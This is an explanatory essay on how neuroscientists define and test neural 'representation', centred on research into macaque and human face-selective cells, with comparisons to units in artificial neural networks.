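# What Brain Representations Mean, and What They Can Tell Us About AI Representations

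## How neurons carry information, and what "representation" means

Neurons are cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. Neuroscientists explain much of perception, memory and action by saying that patterns of these pulses represent things such as the slant of an edge, an animal's position in a room, or a face. Computer scientists likewise describe the numbers inside artificial neural networks, the systems behind current image-recognition and language software, as representations of objects, words or ideas. Neither field has an agreed definition of "representation".

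Some neurons in the temporal lobes of monkeys and people fire far more when a face is in view than when a house is. It is unclear what would justify saying that such a neuron represents faces. The neuron might be responding to roundness or some other feature that faces happen to have. The rest of the brain might not use its firing. Even if it does, the firing might represent something narrower or broader than faces. The same doubts arise for a unit in an artificial network that responds to the same pictures. Whether responding to faces is enough to represent them or some further condition is needed, the same standard applies to the neuron and the unit.

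### Spikes, firing rates and tuning

A neuron receives signals from other cells, and when their combined effect passes a threshold, it sends a pulse, called a spike, down a long fibre to the cells it contacts. Its firing rate is the number of spikes it sends per second.

The Cambridge physiologist Edgar Adrian and his colleague Yngve Zotterman showed why the rate of pulses matters. *The impulses produced by sensory nerve-endings* (Adrian and Zotterman, 1926) describes how they cut down a small frog muscle until it held a single sense organ, stretched it, and recorded the pulses in the one nerve fibre that led away from it. The signals were so small that Adrian could detect them only with electronic valves, which amplified them 5,000 times according to the Nobel Foundation's biography, *Edgar Adrian*. Every pulse had the same size and duration, however hard the pull. Only their rate changed.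 Adrian's Nobel lecture, *The Activity of the Nerve Fibres* (1932), reports that a stretched muscle produced about 10 pulses a second at the start, rising to 50 or more as the stretch increased.

The frog experiments also showed why a firing rate is hard to interpret on its own. The rate depended on how fast the muscle lengthened as well as how far, and it declined over time under a constant stimulus. Thirty pulses a second might therefore mean a small, quick stretch or a large, slow one. Adrian thought this limitation was minor because a stimulus in the body usually affects many sense organs at once. He gave the example of blood pressure. As it rises, each fibre from the pressure sensors in the neck fires faster, and more fibres start firing.

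Three decades later, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used single-cell recording to study what cells in the visual cortex respond to. In *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959), they recorded from the striate cortex, now usually called V1, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, in 24 anaesthetised cats. They found several hundred cells and studied 45 of them closely, for two to nine hours each. A cell's receptive field is the patch of retina from which light can affect the cell. One cell responded weakly to a small round spot of light and not at all to a spot that covered its whole receptive field. It responded strongly to a narrow vertical slit of light, but not to a horizontal slit through the same central point.

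Hubel and Wiesel explained this with the layout of the cell's receptive field. Light on a central region made the cell fire more, and light on either side of that region suppressed its firing. A vertical slit filled the central region and missed the sides, while a horizontal slit fell mostly on the sides.

A graph of such a cell's firing rate against the angle of the slit is called a tuning curve, and the angle at its peak is the cell's preferred orientation. More generally, a neuron's tuning is how its firing rate varies with some feature of the stimulus. Measured tuning depends on which stimuli the experimenter tries. If Hubel and Wiesel had tried only large spots and diffuse light, this cell would have seemed to have nothing to do with vision. Likewise, an orientation tuning curve doesn't show how the cell responds when colour, motion or the rest of the scene changes.

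### What the instruments record

Hubel and Wiesel used a sharpened tungsten wire, which picks up spikes from the cells nearest its tip. Later devices have many more contacts. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (Trautmann, Hesse and colleagues, 2025) reports that the devices available for monkeys were movable probes with up to 64 channels and fixed arrays that have up to 256 channels but reach only the outer part of the cortex.

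Neuropixels probes are silicon needles with contacts packed along their length. *Challenges and opportunities for large-scale electrophysiology with Neuropixels probes* reports that a single neuron's spikes often appear on more than a dozen contacts of the rodent version, which helps to separate that neuron from its neighbours, and that the standard recording span is about 4 mm. That is enough to cross several structures in a mouse's brain. The monkey version that Trautmann and colleagues built is 45 mm long and has 4,416 contacts, of which 384 can record at once. In one session they recorded 446 of the several billion neurons in a macaque's brain simultaneously. In another they recorded 3,029, but not all at the same time, because they switched between five stretches of the probe in separate blocks of trials.

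Single-neuron recording in people depends on surgery. Some patients whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs spend days in hospital with electrodes in their brains so that doctors can find where the seizures begin. During this time, some patients agree to look at pictures or answer questions for researchers. Fine wires on the electrodes detect spikes from individual neurons, usually a few tens of them, in places the doctors chose for medical reasons. Researchers have also used Neuropixels probes in human cortex, but so far in very few people. *Optimal inter-electrode distances for maximizing single unit yield per electrode* uses recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two patients, one under general anaesthesia and one awake.

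Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no surgery and covers the whole brain. It measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by several seconds. Its smallest element, the voxel, is typically a cube two or three millimetres across that holds hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* notes that fMRI can reveal synchronous changes across the brain but lacks the resolution to show what individual cells are doing. A voxel that responds equally to faces and houses may contain separate neurons for each or one set that responds to both, and the average signal is the same in either case.

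### Kinds of neural code

A neural code is a rule that relates neural activity to what it carries information about. In a rate code, only the number of spikes in a given period matters. In a timing code, when the spikes occur also matters, so two bursts of ten spikes can carry different information if their timing differs. *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) expresses the choice of code as a function *f* that reduces the full spike train, *r*, to the part that matters, *f*(*r*). Rate coding is then the hypothesis that *f* keeps only the number of spikes.

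Codes also differ in how widely they spread information across neurons. In a sparse code, only a small fraction of neurons fire for any given stimulus. In a population code, many neurons carry the information jointly. A sparse code can also be a population code, and it can use firing rates to carry information. A neuron has mixed selectivity when it responds to a combination of features, for example, if it responds to a shape's colour more strongly during one task than another.

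Most V1 cells respond to both orientation and contrast, the difference between the light and dark parts of a pattern. This makes them useful for showing what a second neuron adds. An idealised neuron A responds most strongly to vertical stripes and fires at 40 × *c* × cos²θ spikes per second, where *c* is the contrast, from 0 to 1, and θ is the stripes' clockwise tilt from vertical. A second idealised neuron, B, responds most strongly to horizontal stripes and fires at 40 × *c* × sin²θ spikes per second.

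| Stripes | Neuron A | Neuron B | Sum | B's share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical, contrast 50% | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| Tilted 30°, contrast 67% | 20 | 7 | 27 | 25% |
| Tilted 45°, contrast 100% | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% |

Neuron A fires at the same rate in all three cases, so its rate alone isn't enough to work out the tilt. Adding B's rate helps. Because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, the two rates sum to 40*c* at any tilt, so the sum gives the contrast. B's share of the sum is sin²θ at any contrast, so it gives the size of the tilt. The two rates would still be the same for a clockwise tilt and an equal anticlockwise one, but a third neuron that responds most to a diagonal would distinguish them. Real neurons' firing rates also vary between showings of the same picture, so a reliable estimate takes many more than three neurons.

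Pohl and colleagues state the general point that a population of neurons with mixed selectivity can still yield a signal specific to one feature, provided the features are separable in the joint activity. B's share is such a signal. But so far only the experimenter has done the division to compute it, which doesn't show that any later cell in a brain does.

The neural codes for orientation and location are among the best understood. In 1971 O'Keefe and Dostrovsky described place cells in the rat's hippocampus, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Pohl and colleagues review the later work. Many of these cells kept their preferred place when experimenters switched off the lights or changed the smells, and by 1993 Wilson and McNaughton could infer a rat's position from the combined activity of the population. However, place cells fall silent when the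 animal cannot move about. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, each fire at many places, which together form a triangular lattice across the floor.

Evidence about more abstract features is harder to interpret. A cloud with more dots must either cover more area or pack its dots more densely, so a cell that appears to track number may be tracking area or density instead. Pohl and colleagues cite parietal neurons in monkeys whose response to number does not change with the length of a line, and nearby neurons whose response does. Object recognition is harder still, because nobody has a short list of the features by which objects differ. Language and abstract thought have no counterpart to the orientation curve. Researchers cannot study them through the kind of animal experiments that established the simpler codes over decades, and Pohl and colleagues note that work on conceptual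 thought rests largely on behaviour.

### Artificial units in the same terms

An artificial neural network consists of units arranged in layers. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a stored weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function, which in many networks just replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the unit's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. When the network receives a picture, a layer of 1,000 units produces a list of 1,000 numbers. This list is a vector, which can be thought of as a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions. Neuroscientists likewise treat the firing rates of 446 neurons, recorded while one picture is shown, as a vector of 446 numbers.

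Much of the vocabulary for neurons therefore also applies to units in artificial networks. A unit has tuning, in that its activation varies with features of the input. It can have mixed selectivity, and a layer can hold a population code. Read-out, which is how later stages use earlier activity, also has a close parallel. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe the linear decoder, the most common tool for inferring a stimulus from brain activity, as a weighted sum of the responses followed by a threshold, and point out that a single downstream neuron could compute the same thing. A unit in the next layer of an artificial network is designed to perform nearly the same computation.

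The parallel between neurons and artificial units has limits. A standard unit produces one number per input and no spikes, so it has nothing that corresponds to a timing code. The same input normally produces the same activation each time. Researchers can also read every unit in a network and set any of them to any value, which no instrument makes possible in a brain.

### Three claims, and how to test them

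Someone who says that a neuron represents faces may mean that its activity carries information about faces, so that knowing its firing rate would reduce uncertainty about whether a face was present. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age in this sense, whether or not anything uses them. The speaker may also mean that the brain uses the information, so that later stages read it out and the animal would behave differently without it. Or the speaker may mean that the activity is about faces, in which case it can be mistaken. In this sense, if the neuron fires in response to a round clock, the brain has misrepresented the clock as a face.

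Showing that a neural pattern carries information does not establish that the brain uses that information, or what the pattern is about. Kriegeskorte and Douglas observe that pictures of a cat and a dog produce different patterns in the retina, so retinal activity carries information about which animal is in view. Few people would conclude that the retina represents cats. Under Kriegeskorte and Douglas's definition, a pattern represents information if it serves to convey that information to later regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. A representation, on this understanding, is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses because it carries that information. Its content is what it is about, and theories disagree over what determines that content. Researchers can easily show that activations in an artificial network carry information,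 and they can test use directly by changing a unit's activation and watching the output, but neither result establishes what the activation is about.

Pohl and colleagues set out four properties that neuroscientists look for when they claim to have found a representation. The list is meant to state existing practice exactly, not to set a new standard. A response should be sensitive to the feature (it carries information about it), specific to it (little else makes the response vary), invariant to other features, and functional (the brain uses it). The first three have definitions in information theory. The entropy *H* of a variable measures how uncertain its value is, in bits, and the mutual information *I* between two variables measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

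A hypothetical neuron shows how much the scores can differ. It fires at 40 spikes per second in response to a brightly lit face, 30 to a dimly lit face, 10 to a brightly lit house and 5 to a dimly lit house, and each kind of picture appears a quarter of the time. Let *s* be the category (face or house), *n* the lighting and *r* the firing rate.

| Property | Definition | Score for this neuron |
|---|---|---|
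| Sensitivity | *I*(*s*;*r*) / *H*(*s*) | 1 bit / 1 bit = 1 |
| Specificity | *I*(*s*;*r*) / *H*(*r*) | 1 bit / 2 bits = 0.5 |
| Invariance to lighting | 1 − *I*(*n*;*r*\|*s*) / *H*(*r*\|*s*) | 1 − 1 bit / 1 bit = 0 |
| Functionality | *r* causes behaviour that depends on *s* | Unknown from these data |

An observer could tell from the rate, without error, whether the picture shows a face, so sensitivity is perfect. But half of the variation in the rate comes from lighting, which accounts for all the variation that remains once the category is fixed, so invariance is zero. An experimenter who varied only the category would have seen what looked like a perfect face cell. Pohl and colleagues make the same point with apples. Where red apples are ripe and green ones are not, a response to colour looks like a response to ripeness until someone tests a variety that stays green when ripe.

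The scores also explain why researchers don't look for a representation of faces in the retina. Information about a stimulus cannot increase as signals pass from one stage of processing to the next, so no later area can be more sensitive to faces than the signals it receives. But specificity to complex features and invariance to simple ones tend to increase along the visual pathway. V1 is highly sensitive to orientation, while most of its cells have low invariance to contrast, as neurons A and B did.

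Functionality is the hardest of the four to establish, because it concerns causes inside the brain. The most direct test is to change the activity and see whether behaviour changes too. Pohl and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated neurons that respond most strongly to one direction of motion, which biased monkeys' reports towards that direction. When researchers can't intervene, they can hold the stimulus fixed and check whether the activity predicts the animal's choices, including its errors. This evidence is weaker, because the activity might result from the decision rather than cause it.

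Pohl and colleagues also offer a partial test of the claim about content. Suppose researchers have a rule that assigns an angle to each pattern of activity in a brain area. If an animal sees stripes tilted by 30°, but the rule gives 25° and the animal reports 25°, then the activity misrepresented the angle and the report followed the activity. This is a reasonable test for a feature like orientation, where everyone agrees on the scale. But it depends on orientation being the right feature to compare the activity with, and for a cell that fires in response to faces, the dispute is about which feature is the right one.

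### How researchers use the word

In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023), Luis Favela and Edouard Machery, philosophers who work on cognitive science, tried to find out what researchers mean by "representation". They sent 14,338 emails, mostly to academics in the United States, and advertised on blogs and mailing lists. In all, 736 people completed the survey, and the analysis covered the neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers among them who met the inclusion criteria. Participants read four short accounts of experiments in which part of the brain responds to pictures such as faces. For each account, they rated on a seven-point scale whether the brain activity represents the stimulus, carries information about it, is about it, responds to it, processes it or identifies it.

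The great majority in all three disciplines said yes when asked directly whether cognition involves representations. They were much less sure when asked about a specific case. Neuroscientists and psychologists agreed that the activity responded to the stimulus, processed it and carried information about it. On "represents", "is about" and "identifies", their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree". The answers clustered around the middle, so the average did not result from strong agreement and strong disagreement balancing out.

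Each account also varied or added a detail that might be expected to matter:

- Whether the response came from a single neuron or a whole brain area made almost no difference.
- Psychologists were readier to say "represents" when the area responded only to faces than when it responded to houses too. Among neuroscientists the effect was too small to count as significant.
- Placing the area in a wider network for recognising faces, which gave it a function, did not change the ratings for "represents".
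- When an area that responds to faces responded once to a house, neuroscientists and psychologists declined to call this a misrepresentation. Philosophers were less unwilling.

Favela and Machery tentatively concluded that the concept is imprecise. The fourth result seems the most informative, because philosophers who agree on little else about representation agree that a representation can be wrong, unlike a natural sign such as smoke from a fire. Scientists who will not speak of error may be using "representation" to include natural signs as well.

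A more charitable reading of the middling ratings is that participants were being cautious. Two of the accounts offered little more than a correlation between pictures and activity, and someone who applied the four properties strictly should withhold judgement on that evidence. The third result counts against this reading, because information about function should have changed such a person's ratings. But the survey conveyed function only through a description and diagrams of a network, which is much weaker evidence than showing that later areas use the signal. The sample was also self-selected. Even if every participant had come through the emails, only about one in twenty recipients would have finished the survey.

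Middlebrooks (2025), in *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, brought the two philosophers together with three of their critics. Favela would drop the word. Machery has come to think that its looseness may be useful, and Favela compared it with "gene", which biologists in different specialities use in different senses but can still use to talk to one another. The neuroscientist John Krakauer objected that what neuroscientists since Hubel and Wiesel have called representation is informational content, mainly correlational, and has nothing to do with the mental representations that people lose in dementia. Rosa Cao, a philosopher trained in neuroscience, didn't mind researchers using the word for such activity, but she thought it harmful when they slide from one sense to the other and believe they have explained something about the mind.

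## What face-selective cells respond to

The best-studied neurons that might represent faces are in the inferotemporal cortex, the region of the primate temporal lobe that supports object recognition. Charlie Gross was among the first to find them, in macaques in the 1970s, as Taubert, Wardle and Ungerleider recount in *What does a “face cell” want?* (2020). His group recorded from neurons that fired more strongly to faces than to other things, such as hands or faces without eyes, and neuroscientists came to call them face cells. Researchers still disagree about whether that name correctly describes what the cells respond to.

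### From face cells to face patches

Researchers first found face cells by lowering an electrode into the cortex and testing pictures on whatever neurons it reached. Later they used fMRI to choose where to record. In 2003 Doris Tsao and her collaborators discovered that certain regions of the macaque brain are most active when the monkey views a face, according to Caltech's *Cracking the Code of Facial Recognition*. They named these regions face patches. Macaques typically have six in each half of the brain, which *Disparate substrates for head gaze following and face perception* lists as one at the back (posterior lateral, or PL), two in the middle (middle lateral, ML, and middle fundus, MF) and three at the front (anterior lateral, AL, anterior fundus, AF, and anterior medial, AM). To find them, researchers scan a monkey while showing it blocks of faces and blocks of other things, such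 as hands, bodies and fruit, then aim their electrodes at the spots that were more active during the faces.

A common criterion for calling a single cell face-selective is the face selectivity index, which *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties* defines as (*F* − *O*) / (*F* + *O*), where *F* is the cell's average response to faces, measured above its baseline, and *O* is its average response to other objects. The usual cutoff is 1/3, at which the cell responds twice as strongly to faces as to objects. Many recording sites are well above this cutoff. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* (Arcaro et al., 2020) reports an average index of 0.63 in the ML patch of one monkey and 0.64 in another, so the response to faces was more than four times the response to objects.

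Because the index compares averages, it can hide exceptions. Suppose a cell fires at 30 spikes per second to faces, at 5 to each of nine kinds of object, and at 55 to clocks. Its average for objects is 10, so its index is 0.5 and it counts as a face cell, although it responds most strongly to clocks. This example is extreme, but real face cells also respond somewhat to clocks, fruit and single eyes.

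On average, the label "face-selective" still holds when the pictures are much more varied. *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* describes recordings from the ML or AL patch of four monkeys, which saw 700 photographs of animals, people, food, sport and other things. Most of the photographs did not show a face prominently, and the neurons responded most strongly to the ones that did. The separation between responses to the two groups of photographs, measured as *d*′ (the difference between their averages divided by their spread), was between 1.46 and 3.71 in the four monkeys, compared with 0.15 in V1 of a fifth monkey.

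Human recordings give more mixed results. *Single neuron responses underlying face recognition in the human midfusiform face-selective cortex* reports on 78 neurons from a region on the underside of the temporal lobe that responds to faces in fMRI. Thirty-six of them responded to faces, but 17 of those also responded to places. Eleven of the 36 fired less when a face appeared.

### A code for the differences between faces

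A selectivity index does not measure how a cell's response varies from one face to another. *The code for facial identity in the primate brain* (Chang and Tsao, 2017) proposed a formula for that variation.

They first turned faces into numbers. They marked 58 landmarks by hand on each of 200 front-view photographs of faces. The positions of the landmarks describe the shape of a face, such as its width, its hairline and the height of its eyes. They then warped every photograph until its landmarks sat in the average positions, and called the remaining features, such as complexion and hair colour, appearance. They used principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most, to reduce the shape of each face to 25 numbers and its appearance to another 25. Each face is then a point in a 50-dimensional space with the average face at the centre. The procedure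 also works in reverse, so a computer can draw a realistic face from a list of 50 numbers.

Chang and Tsao generated 2,000 faces in this way and showed them to two macaques while they recorded from face-selective cells. They recorded 205 cells in all, 106 in the two middle patches and 99 in AM. For each cell they computed a weighted average of the faces, in which a face counted for more if it had drawn more spikes. The direction from the average face to this weighted average is the cell's preferred axis. The further a face lay along a cell's axis, the more the cell fired. A short formula therefore approximates the response:

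*r* = **c** · **f**

Here **f** is the list of numbers that describes the face, **c** is the list of weights that defines the cell's preferred axis, and *r* is how far the cell's firing rate is above or below its rate for the average face. The dot means multiplying each number in **f** by the matching weight in **c** and adding the results. Geometrically, the cell's response depends only on where the face falls when projected onto the axis.

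In a simple example, a face space has two dimensions, the distance between the eyes and the darkness of the hair, both measured relative to the average face. A cell has weights **c** = (2, 1) on these dimensions. One face, at (3, 0), has widely spaced eyes and hair of average darkness. Another, at (1, 4), has eyes slightly further apart than average and very dark hair.

| | Face (3, 0) | Face (1, 4) |
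|---|---|---|
| Cell with **c** = (2, 1) | 2×3 + 1×0 = 6 | 2×1 + 1×4 = 6 |
| Cell with **c** = (1, 2) | 1×3 + 2×0 = 3 | 1×1 + 2×4 = 9 |

The first cell gives the same response to both faces and to every other face on the line through the two points, so its firing rate alone cannot identify either face. The second cell, whose axis points in a different direction, responds differently to the two faces. Together, the responses 6 and 3 fit only one face, (3, 0). In a space with 50 dimensions, identifying a face this way requires at least 50 cells with different axes.

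The formula predicts that a face can change in 49 independent directions in the 50-dimensional space without affecting a given cell. To test this during the recordings, Chang and Tsao worked out a cell's preferred axis, then immediately generated 144 new faces that varied along that axis and along a second axis at right angles to it, and recorded the same cell's responses. In 22 cells, the variation in firing along the second axis was on average only 8.5% of the variation along the preferred one. Faces that looked very different to a person drew nearly the same response if they had the same position on the cell's preferred axis.

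Even the most selective AM cells, which respond to only a few individuals whichever way the head is turned, had almost flat tuning at right angles to their axes. Researchers had suspected that each of these cells stores an example of a particular person's face, but the firing of such a cell should fall as a face changes in any direction from the stored one. The flat tuning also explains why some of these cells respond to several people who look nothing alike. Chang and Tsao fitted both models to the responses to 1,900 faces and tested them on 100 others. The axis model explained 57% of the variance in firing and the stored-example model 42%. Because the cells' responses varied from one showing of a face to the next, the most a model could explain was about 71%.

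The same formula let Chang and Tsao reconstruct faces from firing rates. They used regression on the responses to 1,999 faces to learn how the 205 firing rates related to the 50 numbers, then estimated the numbers for the one face they had left out and drew the face from them. Among 40 candidate faces, the estimate was closest to the correct one about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. However, they had recorded the cells one after another over many sessions, so the 205 rates used for each reconstruction did not occur together in one brain.

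Rossion and Taubert (2017), in *Commentary: The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, objected to the claim that Chang and Tsao's work had "cracked the code". Other researchers had long ago reported that face cells fire at different rates to different faces, and had proposed that populations of cells identify individuals. According to Rossion and Taubert, hardly anyone had seriously held the opposing view that a single neuron fires for a single face. Their objection is fair about the general idea, but Chang and Tsao added an equation exact enough to predict which different-looking faces a particular cell would fail to distinguish, and the prediction held.

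The more important limit for the meaning of "face cell" is that all 2,000 pictures were faces. A space built from facial landmarks cannot represent a chair, so the formula could not show whether a face cell responds to chairs and faces in the same way.

### The case for a general object code

An object space can include both faces and other objects. To build one, researchers pass many kinds of pictures through an image-classification network, often AlexNet (2012). They record the activations in one of its late layers and use principal component analysis to reduce them to a shorter list of numbers. Each picture is then a point in the space, and **f** can describe a chair as well as a face.

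The general-code view is that a face cell has one preferred axis in this space for all objects, including faces. Faces lie close together in one region, and the axes of face cells point towards it. On this view, a face cell fires most to faces for the same reason that another cell fires most to spiky objects. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (Shi, Bi and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence that the inferotemporal cortex is laid out as a map of the two main dimensions of object space, with the face patches in one quadrant. It also states the view's sharpest prediction, that a cell's axis should be the same whether it is measured with faces or with other objects.

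Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, tested whether face cells respond only to features particular to faces. They recorded from neurons in and around macaque face patches while showing the animals pictures of hundreds of non-face objects. The neurons' responses varied systematically from object to object, and the pattern across objects predicted how face-selective each neuron was. If the cells responded only to features particular to faces, their weak responses to objects such as kettles and shoes should be unrelated to how strongly they respond to faces. Colour and simple shape properties did not account for the relationship, but information from artificial networks trained to classify objects in general, rather than faces, did. The non-face pictures also revealed something about the cells' tuning that the faces did not.

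Three other groups of experiments show that a face cell can fire strongly when no face is present. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon and colleagues (2022) used an algorithm that generates pictures with an artificial network, keeps the ones that make a neuron fire most, and varies them over many rounds. The network can produce almost any picture, including ones that don't show realistic objects. When shown photographs, the neurons generally fired more for those that people found more face-like. They also fired strongly for the synthetic pictures, but people rated these low for "faceness". Bardon and colleagues concluded that the cells are tuned to visual features rather than to the category of faces.

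We would expect this result from an axis code. If *r* = **c** · **f**, the response keeps growing as a picture moves further along the axis, at least until the cell reaches its maximum rate, so the cell has no single best picture. A synthetic image can lie further along the axis than any real face without looking like anything in particular. The finding is good evidence that a face isn't necessary for a strong response, but weaker evidence about what the cell's firing normally indicates, because monkeys never see such pictures outside the laboratory.

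Arcaro and colleagues used more ordinary scenes. The neurons they recorded in ML and PL responded to pictures within a small region near the centre of gaze, one to three degrees across. A body placed there produced little response. But a hat or another object in that region could make the cells fire if it sat above a body, where a face would usually be, even though the features of the face were missing. This counts against the idea that the cells detect only the features inside a face. It can also support the idea that they respond to faces, since the surroundings are evidence that a face is there.

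Illusory faces, such as the "face" in an electrical socket, offer another way to separate a face-like arrangement, two eyes above a mouth, from a real face. Taubert and colleagues found with fMRI that some macaque face patches respond to them. Sharma, Vinken and Livingstone (2023), in *When the whole is only the parts*, found that individual face cells also respond selectively to such objects. Most of the response came from separate parts of the objects, which did not need to be in a face-like arrangement. People need the arrangement to see the socket as a face, so the cells' firing and what a person sees depend on different things. Real faces give a similar result in the PL patch, where most face-selective cells respond almost as strongly to a single eye inside the outline of a face as to a whole face, even if the eye is in the wrong position.

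Recordings from electrodes in the brains of 44 people suggest that illusory faces activate only part of the system that responds to real ones. *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* reports 753 electrode contacts that responded selectively to human faces. Of these, 162 (21.5%) also responded selectively to face-like objects. Only 20 contacts were selective for the objects alone. Like an fMRI voxel, a contact picks up the activity of many cells, so the overlap does not show that the same cells respond to both.

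The studies by Bardon, Arcaro, Sharma and their colleagues show that face-selective cells also fire to things other than faces, but this does not establish a general object code. Other things could still trigger a code used only for faces, just as steam can set off a smoke alarm. Of the studies discussed here, only the one by Vinken and colleagues closely tested the stronger claim that one axis governs a cell's responses to all pictures.

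### A code that switches for faces

The opposing view is that the brain processes faces differently from other objects. The idea first came from human behaviour. People are much better at telling one nose or mouth from another when they see it in a whole, upright face than when they see it alone. Some psychologists therefore proposed that face detection acts as a gate, so that the brain analyses a face's details only after detecting that a face is present. Others pointed to experiments in which stimulating face patches distorted how faces looked, but not how other objects looked.

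Shi and colleagues, including Tsao, compared the two views directly by measuring each cell's axis twice, once with faces and once with objects. They recorded from the ML and AM patches of three macaques with the monkey version of the Neuropixels probe. The main picture set contained 1,525 photographs of human faces and 1,392 of other objects. Each appeared for 150 milliseconds, followed by a gap of the same length, while the monkey kept its eyes on the screen. The team ran all the pictures through AlexNet and described each by its position along 60 dimensions of object space.

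They first counted all the spikes between 50 and 220 milliseconds after a picture appeared. In 151 ML cells for which both axes predicted responses to new pictures, the object axes mostly pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie, as the general view predicts. The face axes of the same cells pointed in all directions. On the main dimension, a cell's weight for faces was almost uncorrelated with its weight for objects (*r* = 0.16), and on the second dimension the correlation was −0.07. Neither axis explained any of the variation in a cell's responses to the other category.

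Shi and colleagues tested whether an axis fitted to one cluster of points predicts badly in a distant cluster even for a cell that has only one axis. They applied the same analysis to AlexNet units, which have a single axis in the space by construction. The face and object axes of those units were correlated, so the method would have found a common axis in the neurons if there had been one.

They then repeated the analysis in 20-millisecond windows. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds, the face and object axes pointed in similar directions, but after about 100 milliseconds the similarity became negative. The object axes hardly changed from 60 milliseconds onwards, while the face axes didn't settle until about 118 milliseconds. In one cell, both axes pointed towards faces at 80–100 milliseconds, but at 120–140 milliseconds the face axis pointed the opposite way. In the two main dimensions of object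 space, 62% of ML cells clearly reversed. In AM, 57% did, and the reversal came later.

A reversal is a change in which faces the cells respond to most, not a loss of response to faces or a switch to preferring objects. The faces furthest along the dimensions that separate faces from objects produce the strongest response early on, but a weaker response than other faces later. Meanwhile, the cells become sensitive to differences that had not affected them before. Shi and colleagues show one cell that became tuned to a combination of features that included the distance between the eyes, the shape of the chin and the complexion. The population's responses also became more varied. Describing 90% of the variation in responses to faces took 79 dimensions in the early window and 91 in the later one.

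The switch is unlikely to be a side effect of strong firing. Pictures of animals' bodies without heads drove the cells harder than some faces did but caused no switch, while some degraded pictures of faces caused one despite producing weak responses. The delay in AM suggests that signals sent back from AM don't cause the switch in ML. Shi and colleagues think that connections within each patch are responsible, and a simulated network in which neighbouring units suppress one another reproduced the reversal. Tsao told The Transmitter, in *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), that the evidence favours local circuits but is not yet "clinching".

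Shi and colleagues trained decoders to reconstruct faces from the firing of 332 ML cells and 154 AM cells. Early activity identified faces best when the decoders used only a few cells, but later activity overtook it as the number of cells grew. This makes sense if early tuning is similar from cell to cell and follows the few dimensions along which faces vary most, while later tuning spreads over many dimensions. Identification also improved at later times for synthetic faces that barely differed in the main dimensions, so the finer tuning itself seems to help distinguish faces.

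Shi and colleagues found the clearest sign that the code changes when they tested decoders on activity from a different time window than the one used for training. A decoder trained on early activity failed completely on later activity from the same cells, and one trained on later activity failed on early activity. The early decoder had, in effect, learned to associate a high firing rate in a certain cell with one kind of face, but 40 milliseconds later a high rate in that cell went with another kind.

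### How averaging over time could hide the switch

Most studies of face cells count spikes over a window of a few hundred milliseconds. If a cell's tuning reverses within the window, the count mixes two codes. In an invented example, three cells each have a positive weight on the main dimension of object space early in the window and a negative weight later. For simplicity, the two periods contribute equally to the count.

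| | Early weight | Later weight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Cell 2 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Cell 3 | +1 | −3 | −1 |

All three cells do the same things in the same order. But an experimenter who used the average would conclude that the first cell prefers faces at one end of the dimension, the second has no preference, and the third prefers faces at the other end. Shi and colleagues explain the scatter of face axes in their averaged data this way. Objects cause no reversal, so averaging preserves their axes.

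The same problem complicates comparisons between earlier results and those of Shi and colleagues. Chang and Tsao decoded faces from spikes counted between 50 and 300 milliseconds, a window that covers both codes, so the single axis they found for each cell was probably a blend of the two. That axis was still useful, because it explained most of the variance that any model could have explained. Shi and colleagues note that the comparison by Vinken and colleagues did not track changes in tuning over time. An average over objects and faces can pick up the early, shared axis and miss what follows. Shahab Bakhtiari, a psychologist at the Université de Montréal who was not involved in the research, told The Transmitter that the two theories may have been looking at the same thing at different times.

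Shi and colleagues say they have resolved the debate. They have good evidence against the strict form of the general view, in which each cell has one axis for all pictures at all times. But the term "face-specific" may be too strong, because many neurons outside the face patches also changed their axes for the pictures to which they responded most, though less strongly and less consistently than neurons inside the patches. The later code for faces may therefore track features particular to faces but be produced by a mechanism that the inferotemporal cortex also applies to other categories.

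### What the switch means for the animal

Shi and colleagues interpret the switch as a move from detecting a face to telling faces apart. Johannes Fahrenfort, a cognitive psychologist at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, told The Transmitter that this is unclear, and that the switch could equally be a change in conscious experience or in perceptual organisation, meaning how the brain groups parts of a picture into things. Yuelin Shi replied that these interpretations don't exclude one another and may describe the same event at different levels. She thinks the data strongly support a move from detection to discrimination.

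We cannot decide between them from the recordings, because the monkeys only looked at the pictures and did not report whether they saw a face or which face it was. The improvement in identification was in the performance of decoders, which Shi and colleagues trained using the correct answers. It shows that later activity contains more of the information needed to tell faces apart. Nobody yet knows whether a monkey's own judgement relies on that information, or whether a monkey that had to respond within a tenth of a second would use the early code. The pictures were also simpler than what monkeys normally see. Each was small, grey and isolated, and disappeared after 150 milliseconds.

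A picture that looks like a face only some of the time could separate the interpretations, because the perception changes while the image stays the same. Tsao predicts that the code will switch when the viewer sees the face in a piece of burnt toast. Her group plans to train macaques to report seeing a face by pointing to its features. In the existing data, illusory faces produced a weaker switch than real ones. That might be because the monkeys saw them as faces only some of the time, or because the cells respond to the image and not to what the animal sees. If the switch followed the monkeys' reports, it would be hard to explain by features of the image alone.

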